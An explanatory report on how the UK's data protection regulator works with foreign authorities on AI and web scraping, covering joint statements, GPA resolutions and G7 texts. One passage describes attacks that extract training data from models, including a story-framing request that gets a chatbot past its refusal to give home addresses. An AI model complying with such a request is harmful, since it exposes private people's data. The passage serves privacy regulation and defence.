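# The UK Information Commissioner's Office and international cooperation on AI and data scraping

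## How the ICO works with regulators abroad

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. It supervises how companies and public bodies use personal data, handles complaints, issues guidance and can fine organisations that break the law. It now does much of its work on artificial intelligence (AI) alongside data protection authorities in other countries. Over the past few years these authorities have published a series of joint documents on AI and on data scraping, the automated extraction of data from the web, and some have gone on to investigate companies together. The documents are not law, and the weight each carries depends on who agreed to it, by what procedure, and what each regulator can do afterwards in its own country.

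### Personal data, lawful basis and borders

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name on a staff page, a photograph, or a forum post that someone could trace to its writer. Information is still personal data when the person has made it public, and most of the dispute over scraping is about this point. A company that copies a profile anybody can read takes on legal duties towards the person the profile describes.

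One of those duties is to have a lawful basis, a legally recognised ground for using the data. Article 6 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, lists consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task and legitimate interests. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a short list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime. A scraper has usually had no contact with the people whose data it collects, so it can rarely rely on consent or contract. That tends to leave legitimate interests, where the organisation must show that it has a genuine purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

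EU law has the same structure, but laws elsewhere vary. Canada's private-sector law rests mainly on consent. The United States has no general federal data protection statute, so its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. Yet a developer in California can collect posts that people in Leeds wrote on a platform with its European base in Dublin, and use them to train a model that people use worldwide. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on election as Chair* (2025), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne said cooperation was needed because personal information crosses borders "at unprecedented volumes and speed".

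A regulator's powers come from its own country's laws. The UK GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the UK or monitor their behaviour there. But the ICO cannot search an office in another country, and it will struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the UK.

### A new legal form, and a lost seat in Europe

The ICO formally became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. The old office was a corporation sole, meaning that one person, the Information Commissioner, held every statutory power. The new one is a body corporate whose executive and non-executive members decide collectively, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provided for the change, which did not itself alter the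 regulator's role or powers, but other parts of the Act added powers, such as the power to require people to attend an interview. References to the Commissioner in UK law now mean the Commission, according to the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025). Below, "ICO" means the regulator under either name.

The last Commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June 2026 after admitting "inappropriate" humour, the first such resignation in the office's 40-year history (Stan, 2026, *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*). The Commission therefore opened without a permanent chair. An interim chief executive, Paul Arnold, and seven non-executive members were running it in late November, when the government launched a review of its culture and governance (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026, *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*).

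Brexit had changed the ICO's position abroad much more than the new legal form did. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU countries' authorities, issues common guidance on the GDPR and can make binding decisions when those authorities disagree over a cross-border case. The ICO lost its seat there when the UK left the EU on 31 January 2020. When the transition period ended that December, it also left the EU's "one-stop shop", under which the authority where a company has its main EU base leads a case and the other authorities concerned have a formal say in the outcome. If the Irish regulator now rules on a platform that millions of Britons use, the ICO has no vote, though it can open its own inquiry under UK law and talk to its Irish counterpart.

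Article 50 of the UK GDPR requires the ICO to take appropriate steps to develop cooperation with authorities abroad and to give and receive help with enforcement, including by assisting with investigations and exchanging information. Section 120 of the Data Protection Act 2018 sets a matching duty for data outside the UK GDPR, mainly data that the police and intelligence services handle. Section 118 and Schedule 14 cover assistance between countries that have joined the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention.

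Section 132 of the 2018 Act restricts what the ICO can share with regulators abroad. It makes it an offence for ICO staff to disclose information about an identifiable person or business that they obtained through their work, unless they have lawful authority. They have that authority if, for example, the ICO needs to make the disclosure to carry out its functions, which include international cooperation. The ICO can therefore pass evidence to a foreign authority, but it has to be able to justify each disclosure, and the foreign authority needs a similar power to send information back. The ICO has signed memoranda of understanding with several authorities, including those of Canada and Australia. These describe how the two sides will share information but give neither side new powers.

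### The Global Privacy Assembly and the G7 Roundtable

The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), the worldwide association of data protection authorities, is the larger of the ICO's two main forums. It first met in 1979, as the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, according to the Guernsey regulator ODPA's *Guernsey’s Data Protection Authority elected to the Executive*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) puts the GPA's membership at over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries.

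The Global Privacy Assembly's *Rules and Procedures* (2024) require each member to be a public body with a basis in law and to have supervising data protection or privacy law as one of its main jobs. Each member must also have adequate powers and independence, and work under legislation compatible with the principal international instruments. The GPA has no legal status, and its members saw no pressing need to give it any.

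The Global Privacy Assembly makes its decisions in a closed session, a yearly meeting that only members and observers attend. The 2026 session was set for 16 and 17 November in Brussels, followed by two days of open programme, according to the Assembly's *Newsletter* (2026). Between meetings, an executive committee of elected members and host authorities runs the association, and working groups of volunteer members do the drafting. The Assembly's *Working Group Reports* lists nine groups that filed reports for the 2025 meeting.

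Two of these groups matter most for scraping and AI. The International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group has been permanent since 2019. It works mainly through closed enforcement sessions, where authorities discuss current concerns about particular companies or practices and look for ways to act together. In 2022–23 it held sessions on TikTok and ChatGPT. It also keeps a handbook on enforcement cooperation and a map of cross-border cases. The authorities of Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway are its co-chairs until December 2026, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025). The ICO is an active member but not a co-chair. It hosted the first closed session of 2025, on age verification and recommender systems, and coordinates a network of cybersecurity staff from different authorities. The French, Hong Kong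 and Korean authorities lead the group on AI with the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025).

The G7 Roundtable is smaller and much newer. It dates from 2021 and brings together the data protection and privacy authorities of the G7 countries and the EU, as Digital Watch's *French CNIL hosts global privacy talks in Paris* describes. The ICO convened the first meeting during the UK's G7 presidency, and the chair has moved with the presidency since. Canada's authority hosted the fifth roundtable in Ottawa in June 2025, and France's CNIL is chair for 2026.

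Three working groups continue the work between the yearly meetings (CNIL, 2026). Japan and Germany lead the one on "data free flow with trust", the G7's phrase for moving data between countries without losing protection. Japan's authority and the FTC lead another on enforcement. The ICO chairs the Emerging Technologies group, which covers AI and has produced a statement on AI and children and a comparison of how G7 countries define anonymous data.

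The Roundtable also helps the ICO stay in regular contact with the European Data Protection Board, which takes part in it and is an observer in a GPA working group that the ICO has chaired. Nothing the two agree in either place has the force of a Board decision.

### Resolutions and joint statements

A Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) resolution starts with a sponsor, either a member authority or a working group, which drafts the text. Under the GPA's rules, the sponsor must find at least four co-sponsors, from different regions and legal traditions as far as possible. It must submit the draft at least eight weeks before the closed session, though the executive committee can allow a later submission in exceptional cases. Members then propose amendments. At the session, the sponsor answers questions, and the members debate the draft and try to reach consensus. If they cannot, a majority of votes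 cast decides. Each country has one vote however many authorities it sends, and abstentions do not count. A member that disagrees can have its dissent noted in the adopted text.

Most of the bargaining happens in those eight weeks. The 2023 agenda, included in the record of the Bermuda meeting (Global Privacy Assembly, 2025), allotted 45 minutes to resolutions on the final morning. That meeting produced seven, according to the list in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions*. The GPA also doesn't seem to apply its own thresholds very strictly. Its *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024) lists three co-sponsors, including the ICO, although the rules ask for four.

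The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) can also issue statements between meetings. Under a procedure from 2020, the executive committee proposes a statement and gives members at least seven days to comment, then 14 days to opt out or abstain. If more than a tenth of members opt out or abstain, the GPA cannot issue the statement in its own name. Members who still support it may publish it as a joint statement.

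To issue a joint statement, a few authorities agree on a draft and others decide whether to sign it. The statement represents only the views of those that sign, and it needs no vote, minimum number of supporters or set timetable. The scraping statement of August 2023 came out of a closed enforcement session, and twelve members of the Enforcement Cooperation Working Group signed it.

Resolutions and joint statements are not legally binding. A company that ignores one breaks no law by doing so, and the authorities that support them can enforce only their own statutes. A resolution is issued in the name of the whole assembly, including countries whose delegates abstained or voted against it, and it has to suit very different legal systems, so its wording tends towards general principle. A joint statement can be more specific because each signatory has chosen to sign it. It can also address companies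 directly, and the ICO's signature gives them some indication of how the ICO is likely to interpret UK law. If conduct that goes against a joint statement also breaches the UK GDPR, the ICO can fine the company under that law up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The ICO's posts

Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, chaired the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) from 2018 to 2021, according to the GPA's *Executive Committee*. The chair is always one of the committee's elected members, so the ICO had a seat throughout. The ICO also ran the GPA's 2020 annual meeting, held online because of the pandemic. Edwards, who followed Denham at the ICO, had also chaired the GPA, from 2014 to 2017, as New Zealand's privacy commissioner.

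The UK has no seat on the committee whose membership was set in May 2026. Dufresne has been chair since September 2025, and the other members come from Bulgaria, Jersey, South Africa, Korea, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Guernsey. Jersey and Guernsey do not represent the UK, as they have their own data protection laws and regulators.

The ICO has kept its influence over drafting at the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA). The GPA's *Global Frameworks and Standards Working Group Annual report* (2025) shows that the ICO chaired the group in 2023 and still did in July 2025. The ICO also led the writing of a set of GPA principles on data sharing for the public good, which the authorities finished in mid-2024.

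### A text the ICO led: the 2023 resolution on global standards

The 2023 resolution on achieving global data protection standards, which the frameworks group produced, is the clearest example of the ICO steering a text from beginning to end. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Frameworks and Standards Working Group Report* (2023) describes how the group developed it. In its first year, the group compared ten global and regional data protection frameworks and found that their principles and rights overlapped heavily. A second study compared the frameworks' tools for sending data abroad. The GPA then asked the group to write a statement of what "high standards" means, based on this common ground.

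The group started from the Madrid Resolution of 2009, the last time the GPA had set out general standards, and found much of it still valid. It then surveyed members on the old principles and on newer ones from recent laws. It asked them whether each principle was still relevant, whether it needed more emphasis, whether their own legislation contained it, and whether they were pressing for a change in the law. The group used the answers to write a draft, which the GPA adopted in Bermuda that October.

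*GPA Resolution on Achieving Global Data Protection Standards*, a summary by the Philippines' National Privacy Commission, lists seven principles: lawfulness and fairness, purpose specification, necessity and proportionality, data quality, transparency, privacy by design and default, and accountability. Several of these are hard to reconcile with scraping. Purpose specification, for instance, means that an organisation should not use data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Transparency means telling people clearly what happens to their data, which is hard for a company that has copied millions of profiles and has no relationship with their owners. The resolution also calls for enforceable rights and independent authorities. Its requests, however, are directed at the regulators themselves, who are to promote the principles and urge lawmakers to consult regulators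 when writing or amending data protection laws.

Over the following year, the group's members promoted the resolution by presenting it to the Council of Europe and the UN, raising it with their governments and publishing a set of frequently asked questions. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Frameworks and Standards Working Group Annual report* (2024) notes that the UN's special rapporteur on privacy then referred to the resolution in a report to the Human Rights Council. That reference is the most concrete result in the annual report, which the ICO's working group wrote about its own work. The annual report names no country that changed a law because of the resolution, but nine months is a short time for legislation, and many members' laws already contained most of the seven principles.

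## The joint statements on data scraping of 2023 and 2024

Twelve GPA members issued a joint statement on 24 August 2023, two months before the GPA adopted its resolution on global standards. They told social media companies and other websites what they should do to protect the personal data on their pages from scrapers. Sixteen authorities published a follow-up statement on 28 October 2024, after about a year of talks with the industry.

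### Who wrote the 2023 statement, and who signed it

Australia's regulator did most of the early work. In May 2021 Hong Kong's authority chaired a session of the Enforcement Cooperation Working Group on a scraping incident at Facebook, and in June Australia led one on scraping in general, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2023). Participants compared their laws and their closed cases, and discussed whether to act jointly. Several were keen, so Australia set up a sub-group. The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2022) records that members saw an outline of an open letter in February 2022 and sent Australia their comments. Australia and Canada circulated the final draft in July 2023.

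The ICO contributed more to running the working group behind the joint statement than to drafting the statement. It co-chaired the group with Canada and the US FTC from 2019 to 2021 and served as its secretariat until October 2021. It also wrote the framework for the group's confidential sessions, with help from Gibraltar's authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The group's reports do not record the ICO drafting anything on scraping. The ICO's deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, signed the statement.

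The other signatories were the authorities of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Jersey, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. None came from an EU member state, although Norway applies the GDPR as part of the European Economic Area. Ireland's regulator, which leads EU cases against several of the largest platforms, did not sign.

No American regulator signed the statement either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor, that the FTC and the California Privacy Protection Agency both belong to the GPA, and suggested that the First Amendment was the likely reason they did not sign. The amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, which can include collecting and republishing public information. The firm also pointed out that recent state privacy laws broadly exclude "publicly available" information. This explanation is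 the firm's inference, and the firm quotes neither agency. The inference fits the statement's wording, which claims only that data protection law covers public information "in most jurisdictions". Lack of interest seems a less likely explanation, since the FTC was still co-chairing the working group when the scraping project began.

The signatories sent their statement to four American companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X Corp.) and two Chinese ones (ByteDance and Sina). None of the six companies' home regulators signed it. Hong Kong's authority did, but it does not supervise companies in mainland China.

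### Five harms, and duties for scrapers and hosts

The Hong Kong regulator PCPD's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023) lists five harmful uses of scraped data. Attackers can use contact details to write convincing phishing messages. Fraudsters can apply for loans in someone else's name or set up fake profiles. Scraped photographs can end up in facial recognition databases, which the signatories treat as part of a wider problem of monitoring and profiling. Foreign governments or intelligence agencies can collect information for unauthorised purposes. Marketers can send bulk spam. The signatories also say that people lose control of their information more generally, because someone who deletes a profile cannot delete the copies that scrapers have already made.

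The 2023 statement does not mention generative AI or the training of AI models. Although ChatGPT had been public for nine months and the working group had held a session on it that May, the group had outlined the statement before ChatGPT existed, with incidents like Facebook's in mind. *ICO Issues Statement on Social Media Data Scraping for AI* (Greenberg, 2024) describes the 2024 follow-up as the second joint statement on scraping for AI training, but it was the first to address training.

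The signatories write that anyone who scrapes personal data must comply with data protection law, even if the data is public. Most of the text, however, is about the websites that host the data, which the signatories say must protect it from unlawful scraping. They say what hosts "should" do, but add that many of these expectations are explicit legal requirements in particular countries, or that courts and regulators may read them into the law. They do not specify the countries or laws, an omission that the law firm ZwillGen's *International Data Authorities Urge Social Media Companies* (2023) criticises. It also observes that the signatories in effect treat scraping as a matter of data security.

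Article 32 of the UK GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with appropriate technical and organisational measures. If a security breach leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it, the organisation must normally report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

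The signatories say that mass scraping can be a reportable data breach in many jurisdictions. This can be so even when anyone may read the pages, because the host opened them to people looking at them one by one, and copying millions of them by machine is a different sort of access with different risks. Bonner said in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Joint statement on data scraping and data protection* (2023) that such incidents "may require reporting to the ICO", which allows that some may not.

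### How the recommended controls work

The signatories want hosts to combine several controls, in proportion to the sensitivity of the data. One is to give a team or named people the job of setting up defences, watching for scraping and responding to it. Otherwise, engineers may see a surge in page views as a capacity problem and not report it to anyone who handles data protection.

Rate limiting caps the number of profiles that one account can visit in an hour or a day. Once an account reaches the cap, the site slows or refuses further requests. Hosts should also watch how quickly and aggressively a new account starts looking for other users. A new member usually looks up a few friends, while a scraper's account may go through hundreds of strangers in its first hour.

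Other controls are meant to detect bots, programs that carry out repetitive tasks automatically. The signatories give the example of one account being used from several places within a short time, which suggests that a group of machines is sharing it. The site can respond with a CAPTCHA, a test, such as reading distorted text, that should be easy for a person and hard for a program. It can also block the IP address, the number that identifies the scraper's internet connection, though a scraper with many addresses can switch to another.

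Once scraping has happened, the host can send a cease-and-desist letter, demand that the scraper delete the data and confirm the deletion, or go to court to enforce its terms of use. How well these measures work depends on the court. In January 2024, a US court ruled in favour of the scraping company Bright Data and against Meta, which agreed the next month to drop the rest of its case and not appeal, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Scraping Battles*. The host should also notify regulators and the people affected wherever the law treats the incident as a breach. Notification lets people look out for phishing and fraud.

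The signatories ask for several controls together because a scraper with many accounts can get around a limit on views per account. Suppose that a network has 10 million public profiles and lets each account view 500 a day. Copying all of them takes 10,000,000 ÷ 500 = 20,000 account-days. A scraper with one account would need about 55 years, but one with 2,000 accounts would need only 10 days, and none of its accounts would exceed the limit. Cutting the limit to 50 views would get in the way of recruiters and other heavy users, and a scraper with 20,000 accounts could still finish in 10 days.

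The network has to make accounts harder to obtain and keep. It can put a CAPTCHA on the sign-up page, flag new accounts that view 500 strangers on their first day, and look for groups of accounts that share a few IP addresses. If these checks let it close 1,800 of the 2,000 accounts at the start, the remaining 200 will need 100 days. That gives the responsible team time to find them and the lawyers time to write to whoever controls them.

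Because scrapers adapt, the signatories also expect hosts to test and update their controls and to collect figures on scraping incidents. Bot detection involves recording what users do and where they connect from, and the signatories remind hosts that data protection law covers those records too. They advise users to read the site's policy on sharing data, use the privacy settings, and think about how a post might look years later. They say a user who suspects unlawful scraping should contact the website first and, if its answer is unsatisfactory, complain to the data protection authority.

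### What the companies told the regulators

The signatories invited social media companies to show within a month how they met these expectations, and said they would share any replies among themselves and might publish them. Wilson Sonsini predicted a "sweep", in which regulators check many companies' compliance at once. The regulators chose instead to hold talks in writing and online, led by Canada, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Working Group Report* (2024). An official from the Canadian regulator told Canada's Parliament that the regulators wanted to learn about best practices and might then make recommendations (evidence reproduced on openparliament.ca).

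In early 2024 the ICO told the Cybersecurity Law Report that five of the companies had sent comments and that the regulators planned to publish a summary in April. The Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), submitted by Canada's regulator, also states that five of the six companies replied. Neither source names the sixth. The summary was then delayed. The Global Privacy Assembly's *IEWG 2024 Workplan* (2024) made Canada responsible for publishing a final statement, "ideally in August", and it appeared at the end of October. The authorities do not appear to have published the individual replies.

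The regulators also heard from the Mitigating Unauthorized Scraping Alliance, which had approached them. A commercial scraping company, which they do not name, also approached them to explain how it tried to collect public data lawfully. The regulators report no talks with academic researchers or groups representing users.

Most of what the regulators learned therefore came from companies with a stake in the outcome. PCPD's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024) reports that the companies "generally confirmed" that they already had many of the recommended measures in place, but it does not specify which company had which measure. The signatories had asked hosts in 2023 to collect figures on scraping incidents, but they published none. This evidence does not show whether scraping became less common or whether any company changed its practice because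 of the 2023 statement. The regulators were pleased with the project and, in the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), present it as a cheaper alternative to joint investigations, but their only evidence of better protection is what the companies told them.

### What the October 2024 statement added

Guernsey and Spain had endorsed the 2023 statement after its publication, and Israel and Monaco brought the number of signatories to 16 for the 2024 follow-up. (The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024) refers to "16 other" authorities, but the statement lists 16 in all.) The Spanish authority was the only one from an EU country, and there was still none from the United States. Bonner signed for the ICO again, and the ICO published its own news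 item on the same day (DataGuidance, 2024).

The companies had described some defences not on the 2023 list. For example, a platform can give accounts random web addresses so that a scraper cannot find profiles by trying numbers in sequence. It can also vary the design of its pages, which disrupts programs that look for a name or photograph in a fixed place. The companies said that scrapers now used AI to imitate real users, and that they themselves were using AI to detect scraping.

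The signatories said that small firms must protect the data they host too. Rate limits, CAPTCHAs and some bot detection can be affordable, and a small firm can hire a specialist, though it remains responsible for the data. Firms should publish no more personal data than they can adequately protect. If this rule is taken seriously, a local sports club that cannot afford any defences might have to take its members' photographs and contact details off its public pages.

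Some of the new material concerns scraping that platforms allow. Several companies said they let others collect data in bulk for commercial reasons, under terms that require the collector to obey the law. They admitted that it was hard to tell whether collectors kept to the agreed purposes. The signatories replied that a contract cannot by itself make scraping lawful. The platform must have a lawful basis for giving access, be open about the scraping it permits, and obtain consent where the law requires it. The signatories suggested that the contract specify which data the collector may take, for what purposes, and what happens if it breaks the terms. The platform should then check that the collector complies, and act if it does not.

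The signatories see advantages in providing lawful access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program requests data from another. The collector identifies itself with credentials, and the platform can log its requests and cut it off if it misuses the data. A scraper using ordinary web pages is much harder to distinguish from ordinary visitors. The signatories accept that APIs are not impenetrable.

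The signatories also asked the companies about their use of scraped data to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write that companies must comply with data protection law and any specific AI laws when they develop generative AI with scraped personal data or with data from their own platforms. This includes social networks that train models on their users' posts, which they can do without scraping. The signatories also call on companies to follow the principles in the GPA's 2023 resolution on generative AI.

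But they do not say when such training is lawful, which is what a developer would most want to know. A common answer would have been hard to write because the signatories' laws differ on when a company needs consent. Instead, the statements point to the work of individual regulators, including a consultation on generative AI that the ICO was running.

The 2024 statement added a warning that hosts without adequate safeguards could face enforcement action. Regulators already had the power to take such action. Ireland's data protection regulator had fined Meta €265 million in November 2022, partly for failing to prevent scraping. The working group's programme for 2025–26, in the Global Privacy Assembly's report of July 2025, includes no third statement or other new project on scraping.

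### The burden on hosts and the cost to research

Hosts can fairly complain that the regulators have made them answerable for what other people do. The signatories reply that scrapers have duties too, and in 2024 they specifically reminded commercial scrapers of this. They also regard protection from scraping as part of the security that any organisation owes the people whose data it holds. Holding hosts responsible has a practical advantage, because a regulator can write to Meta but may never find out who is running 2,000 fake accounts. The signatories also found the platforms "motivated" to stop unauthorised scraping. The platforms have commercial reasons to do so, as their users' posts are valuable to competitors and AI developers. The burden is harder to justify for small hosts, which gain much less from keeping scrapers out.

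The signatories concede a more basic weakness in the controls, which is that careful scraping in small volumes can look just like ordinary use. In the invented network above, someone could copy the profiles of 400 employees of one company in a day from a single account without reaching the limit. The signatories answer that layered controls can still be effective against mass scraping, which multiplies the harm across many people. That is a reasonable defence where the threat is spam or a vast facial recognition database, but it does little for the 400 employees if someone copies their profiles to plan a phishing attack on their company.

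Restrictions on scraping may also obstruct useful research. The signatories recognise the value of such research and note that the law sometimes requires platforms to open their data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, can require very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks in the EU. Where platforms choose to help researchers, the signatories suggest an API as a safeguard, but insist on a lawful basis, because not every country's law makes an exception for research. A platform may refuse API access to a researcher investigating its own conduct, and the signatories do not say when that researcher may scrape instead.

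## What the G7 and the Global Privacy Assembly have said about AI

Most questions about training AI models are covered in texts other than the scraping statements of 2023 and 2024. The earliest of these came from the G7 Roundtable, which met in Tokyo in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and issued a statement on generative AI on 21 June. Its main legal point is that current law already applies to generative AI, even while countries are still working on AI-specific laws. The EU was negotiating its AI Act that summer, so a developer might otherwise have argued that the rules for training a chatbot did not exist yet.

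The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) lists eight areas of concern. One is the legal authority to use personal data, especially children's, in training and testing a model, in people's conversations with it and in its output. The others are security, the accuracy and fairness of output, transparency, technical documentation, people's rights over their data, the division of responsibility among companies that build on each other's models, and limits on how much data a developer collects.

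The authorities also cited the Italian regulator, the Garante, which had temporarily suspended a generative AI service over possible breaches of the GDPR. They did not name the service, which was ChatGPT. The Garante lifted the suspension after the provider improved transparency and made it easier for people to use their rights. The case supports the authorities' legal point, since the Garante needed no AI law to take ChatGPT offline across Italy. The authorities themselves concluded more mildly that companies should pay close attention to regulators' guidance and, where appropriate, talk to the regulators.

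The G7 authorities issued the statement as a group, without a list of signatories. The ICO therefore endorses it as much as the others do, but the text does not show who drafted which part.

### How a model can leak its training data

On security, the authorities were worried about attackers who "invert" a model to recover personal data from its training set. Researchers usually use the term "model inversion" only for working backwards from a model's outputs. For example, a facial recognition model might score how closely a photograph matches each person in its training set. An attacker who wants to know what Anna looks like starts with a grey image, changes a few pixels, keeps the changes that raise Anna's score, and repeats this thousands of times. This can produce a blurred but recognisable image of her face.

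Chatbots can also leak data in a simpler way. A language model learns to predict the next word, and if a passage is very unusual or appears many times in the training data, the model may reproduce it word for word. Somebody who types the first line of a person's contact details may get the rest. Researchers tend to call this training data extraction, but the G7 authorities' wording, "extract or reproduce", covers both kinds of leak.

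Developers have partial defences, such as deleting duplicate passages before training or blocking outputs that look like phone numbers. They can also add random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. This gives stronger protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

The authorities mention a second kind of attack, which targets the privacy safeguards. For example, a chatbot may refuse to give out home addresses but reveal one when a user asks for a short story in which a character reads it aloud.

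### The 2023 resolution on generative AI

The GPA adopted its own text on 20 October 2023, at the Bermuda meeting where it also adopted the resolution on global standards. The European Data Protection Supervisor sponsored the text, and the ICO was one of 19 co-sponsors. The national authorities of Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan also co-sponsored it, leaving the United States as the only G7 country without a co-sponsor.

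The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) lists nine principles: lawful basis, purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy, transparency, security, privacy by design and default, the rights of individuals, and accountability. These are familiar from the GDPR, but the Assembly's members applied them to generative AI in more detail than the G7 authorities had, and went further in several places.

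The G7 authorities had named legal authority only as a concern, but under the Global Privacy Assembly's resolution, a generative AI system must have a legal basis even when the personal data is publicly accessible. Where the law requires a basis, the developer must identify it at the outset, and must do so separately for collecting data, training and testing, users' conversations, and generated content. This would stop a company from assuming that its legal basis for using chat logs also covers scraped text.

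Developers must also establish that a system is "both legal and safe" before they launch it. In most data protection enforcement, a regulator finds fault after the product is out. The members did not explain what would count as sufficient proof or who would check it.

Two further demands would make checking easier. The first is that developers document where their data sets came from, what legal authority and licences they have for them, and how they filtered them. Without this documentation, a person who suspects that a company used her old forum posts is unlikely to find out. The second is that developers allow outside auditors to assess how a model works, test its output for errors and bias, and recommend changes.

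### A model trained on ten million profiles

Suppose a developer scrapes all 10 million profiles from the invented network in the previous section and uses them to train a general-purpose chatbot. One of the profiles belongs to Jane, a nurse.

The developer needs a lawful basis, which in the UK will probably have to be legitimate interests. But profiles also mention illnesses, religious beliefs and trade union membership. The UK GDPR treats this information as special category data and forbids its use unless a further condition applies. One condition covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". This might include Jane's own post about her cancer treatment, but not a friend's comment wishing her well after chemotherapy. Software sorting through 10 million profiles will not reliably tell the two apart.

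Under the 2023 resolution's principle of data minimisation, developers may train on personal data only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after assessing the impact on privacy. A general chatbot needs a great deal of varied text but has little need for people's phone numbers. Developers can filter out phone numbers and email addresses because they follow regular patterns, but if 10 million profiles each contain one phone number, a filter that catches 99% of them still leaves 100,000. Names are harder to filter because many are also ordinary words. Removing names may not be enough either, since a description such as "the only night nurse on the island" still identifies the nurse to her neighbours.

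The accuracy principle is even harder to apply. The members wrote that developers must review their data and exclude false or misleading information. Nobody can check 10 million profiles against the facts, and some that were true when scraped will be out of date by the time the chatbot is released. Even if the data were accurate, the chatbot generates likely sequences of words, so it may attribute another Jane's criminal conviction to this one. An engineer could not fix this by correcting Jane's entry, because the model has no such entry.

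For the same reason, erasure is the hardest of the four. If Jane asks the developer to delete her data, it can remove her profile from the training set, provided it kept the set and can find her in it. Removing the profile's influence from the model is harder because training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time, and each weight reflects an enormous number of texts. The developer could retrain the model without her profile, but that may take weeks and cost a lot of money, and another request may soon require it to do so again. Techniques called machine unlearning try to adjust the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the profile. It is difficult to prove that they have worked, since information that no longer appears in answer to one question may still appear in answer to another.

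Most developers would find it easier to block any output about Jane. This may well be enough for her, but it leaves the model unchanged, and an attacker might get round the filter. The filter could also block output about other people who share her name. If the developer has published the weights, other people will have copies that it can't filter or recall.

The resolution obliges developers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" so that people can exercise the right to erasure where the law provides it. The members did not specify whether deleting the data from the training set is enough or whether the developer must also change the model. The answer depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that regulators must decide that question case by case.

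### Two resolutions without the ICO's name

The GPA adopted no resolution specifically on AI in 2024, but the G7 authorities issued a statement in Rome on 11 October that year on the role of data protection authorities in "fostering trustworthy AI". It again came from the whole group, including the ICO, and concerned regulators more than developers. According to the GPA members' later summary, it described data protection authorities as being at the forefront of shaping how data is governed as AI develops, in cooperation with other authorities. The timing mattered because the AI Act had just come into force and EU countries were choosing who would supervise it. The regulators were arguing for their own importance, which was reasonable given how much personal data goes into AI systems.

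The Roundtable next met in Ottawa in June 2025 and adopted a communiqué and a statement, both listed on the website of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Neither seems to have had much influence on the GPA, whose members cited the Rome statement but neither Ottawa text when they addressed AI again in Seoul that September.

The GPA adopted two AI resolutions in Seoul. Australia's regulator sponsored one on training data, with 15 co-sponsors. Canada's regulator sponsored the other, on human oversight, on behalf of the GPA's AI working group, with 13 co-sponsors. The ICO did not sponsor or co-sponsor either. The texts note the FTC's abstention from both resolutions but no abstention by the ICO, so nothing suggests that the ICO opposed them.

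The ICO's documented support for the Global Privacy Assembly's work on AI was weaker in 2025 than in 2023, but the difference is easy to overstate. Like the ICO, the German federal and Japanese authorities co-sponsored the 2023 resolution but were missing from both lists in 2025. The ICO was also still co-sponsoring other work in 2024, when it backed the Assembly's *Resolution on Data Free Flow with Trust*, about moving data between countries.

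### What the 2025 resolutions made more specific

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge and varied body of data, to fine-tuning, in which the developer trains it further on a smaller set for a particular task. Its eight principles are much like the nine from 2023, but some of the detail is new.

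The members wrote that public availability "does not automatically imply a lawful basis", and that developers must consider what the people concerned could reasonably expect. Jane might expect a hospital to read her profile before offering her a job, but she would be less likely to expect a developer to train a chatbot on it.

The members were stricter than before about reuse. A company that wants to use personal data for a new purpose needs consent or legal authority, unless the new purpose is compatible with the original one. This is difficult for a social network that collected posts in 2012 to show them to people's friends and now wants to train a model on them. It may be less difficult for a scraper, which can say that training was its purpose from the start, but the scraper would still have to address people's reasonable expectations.

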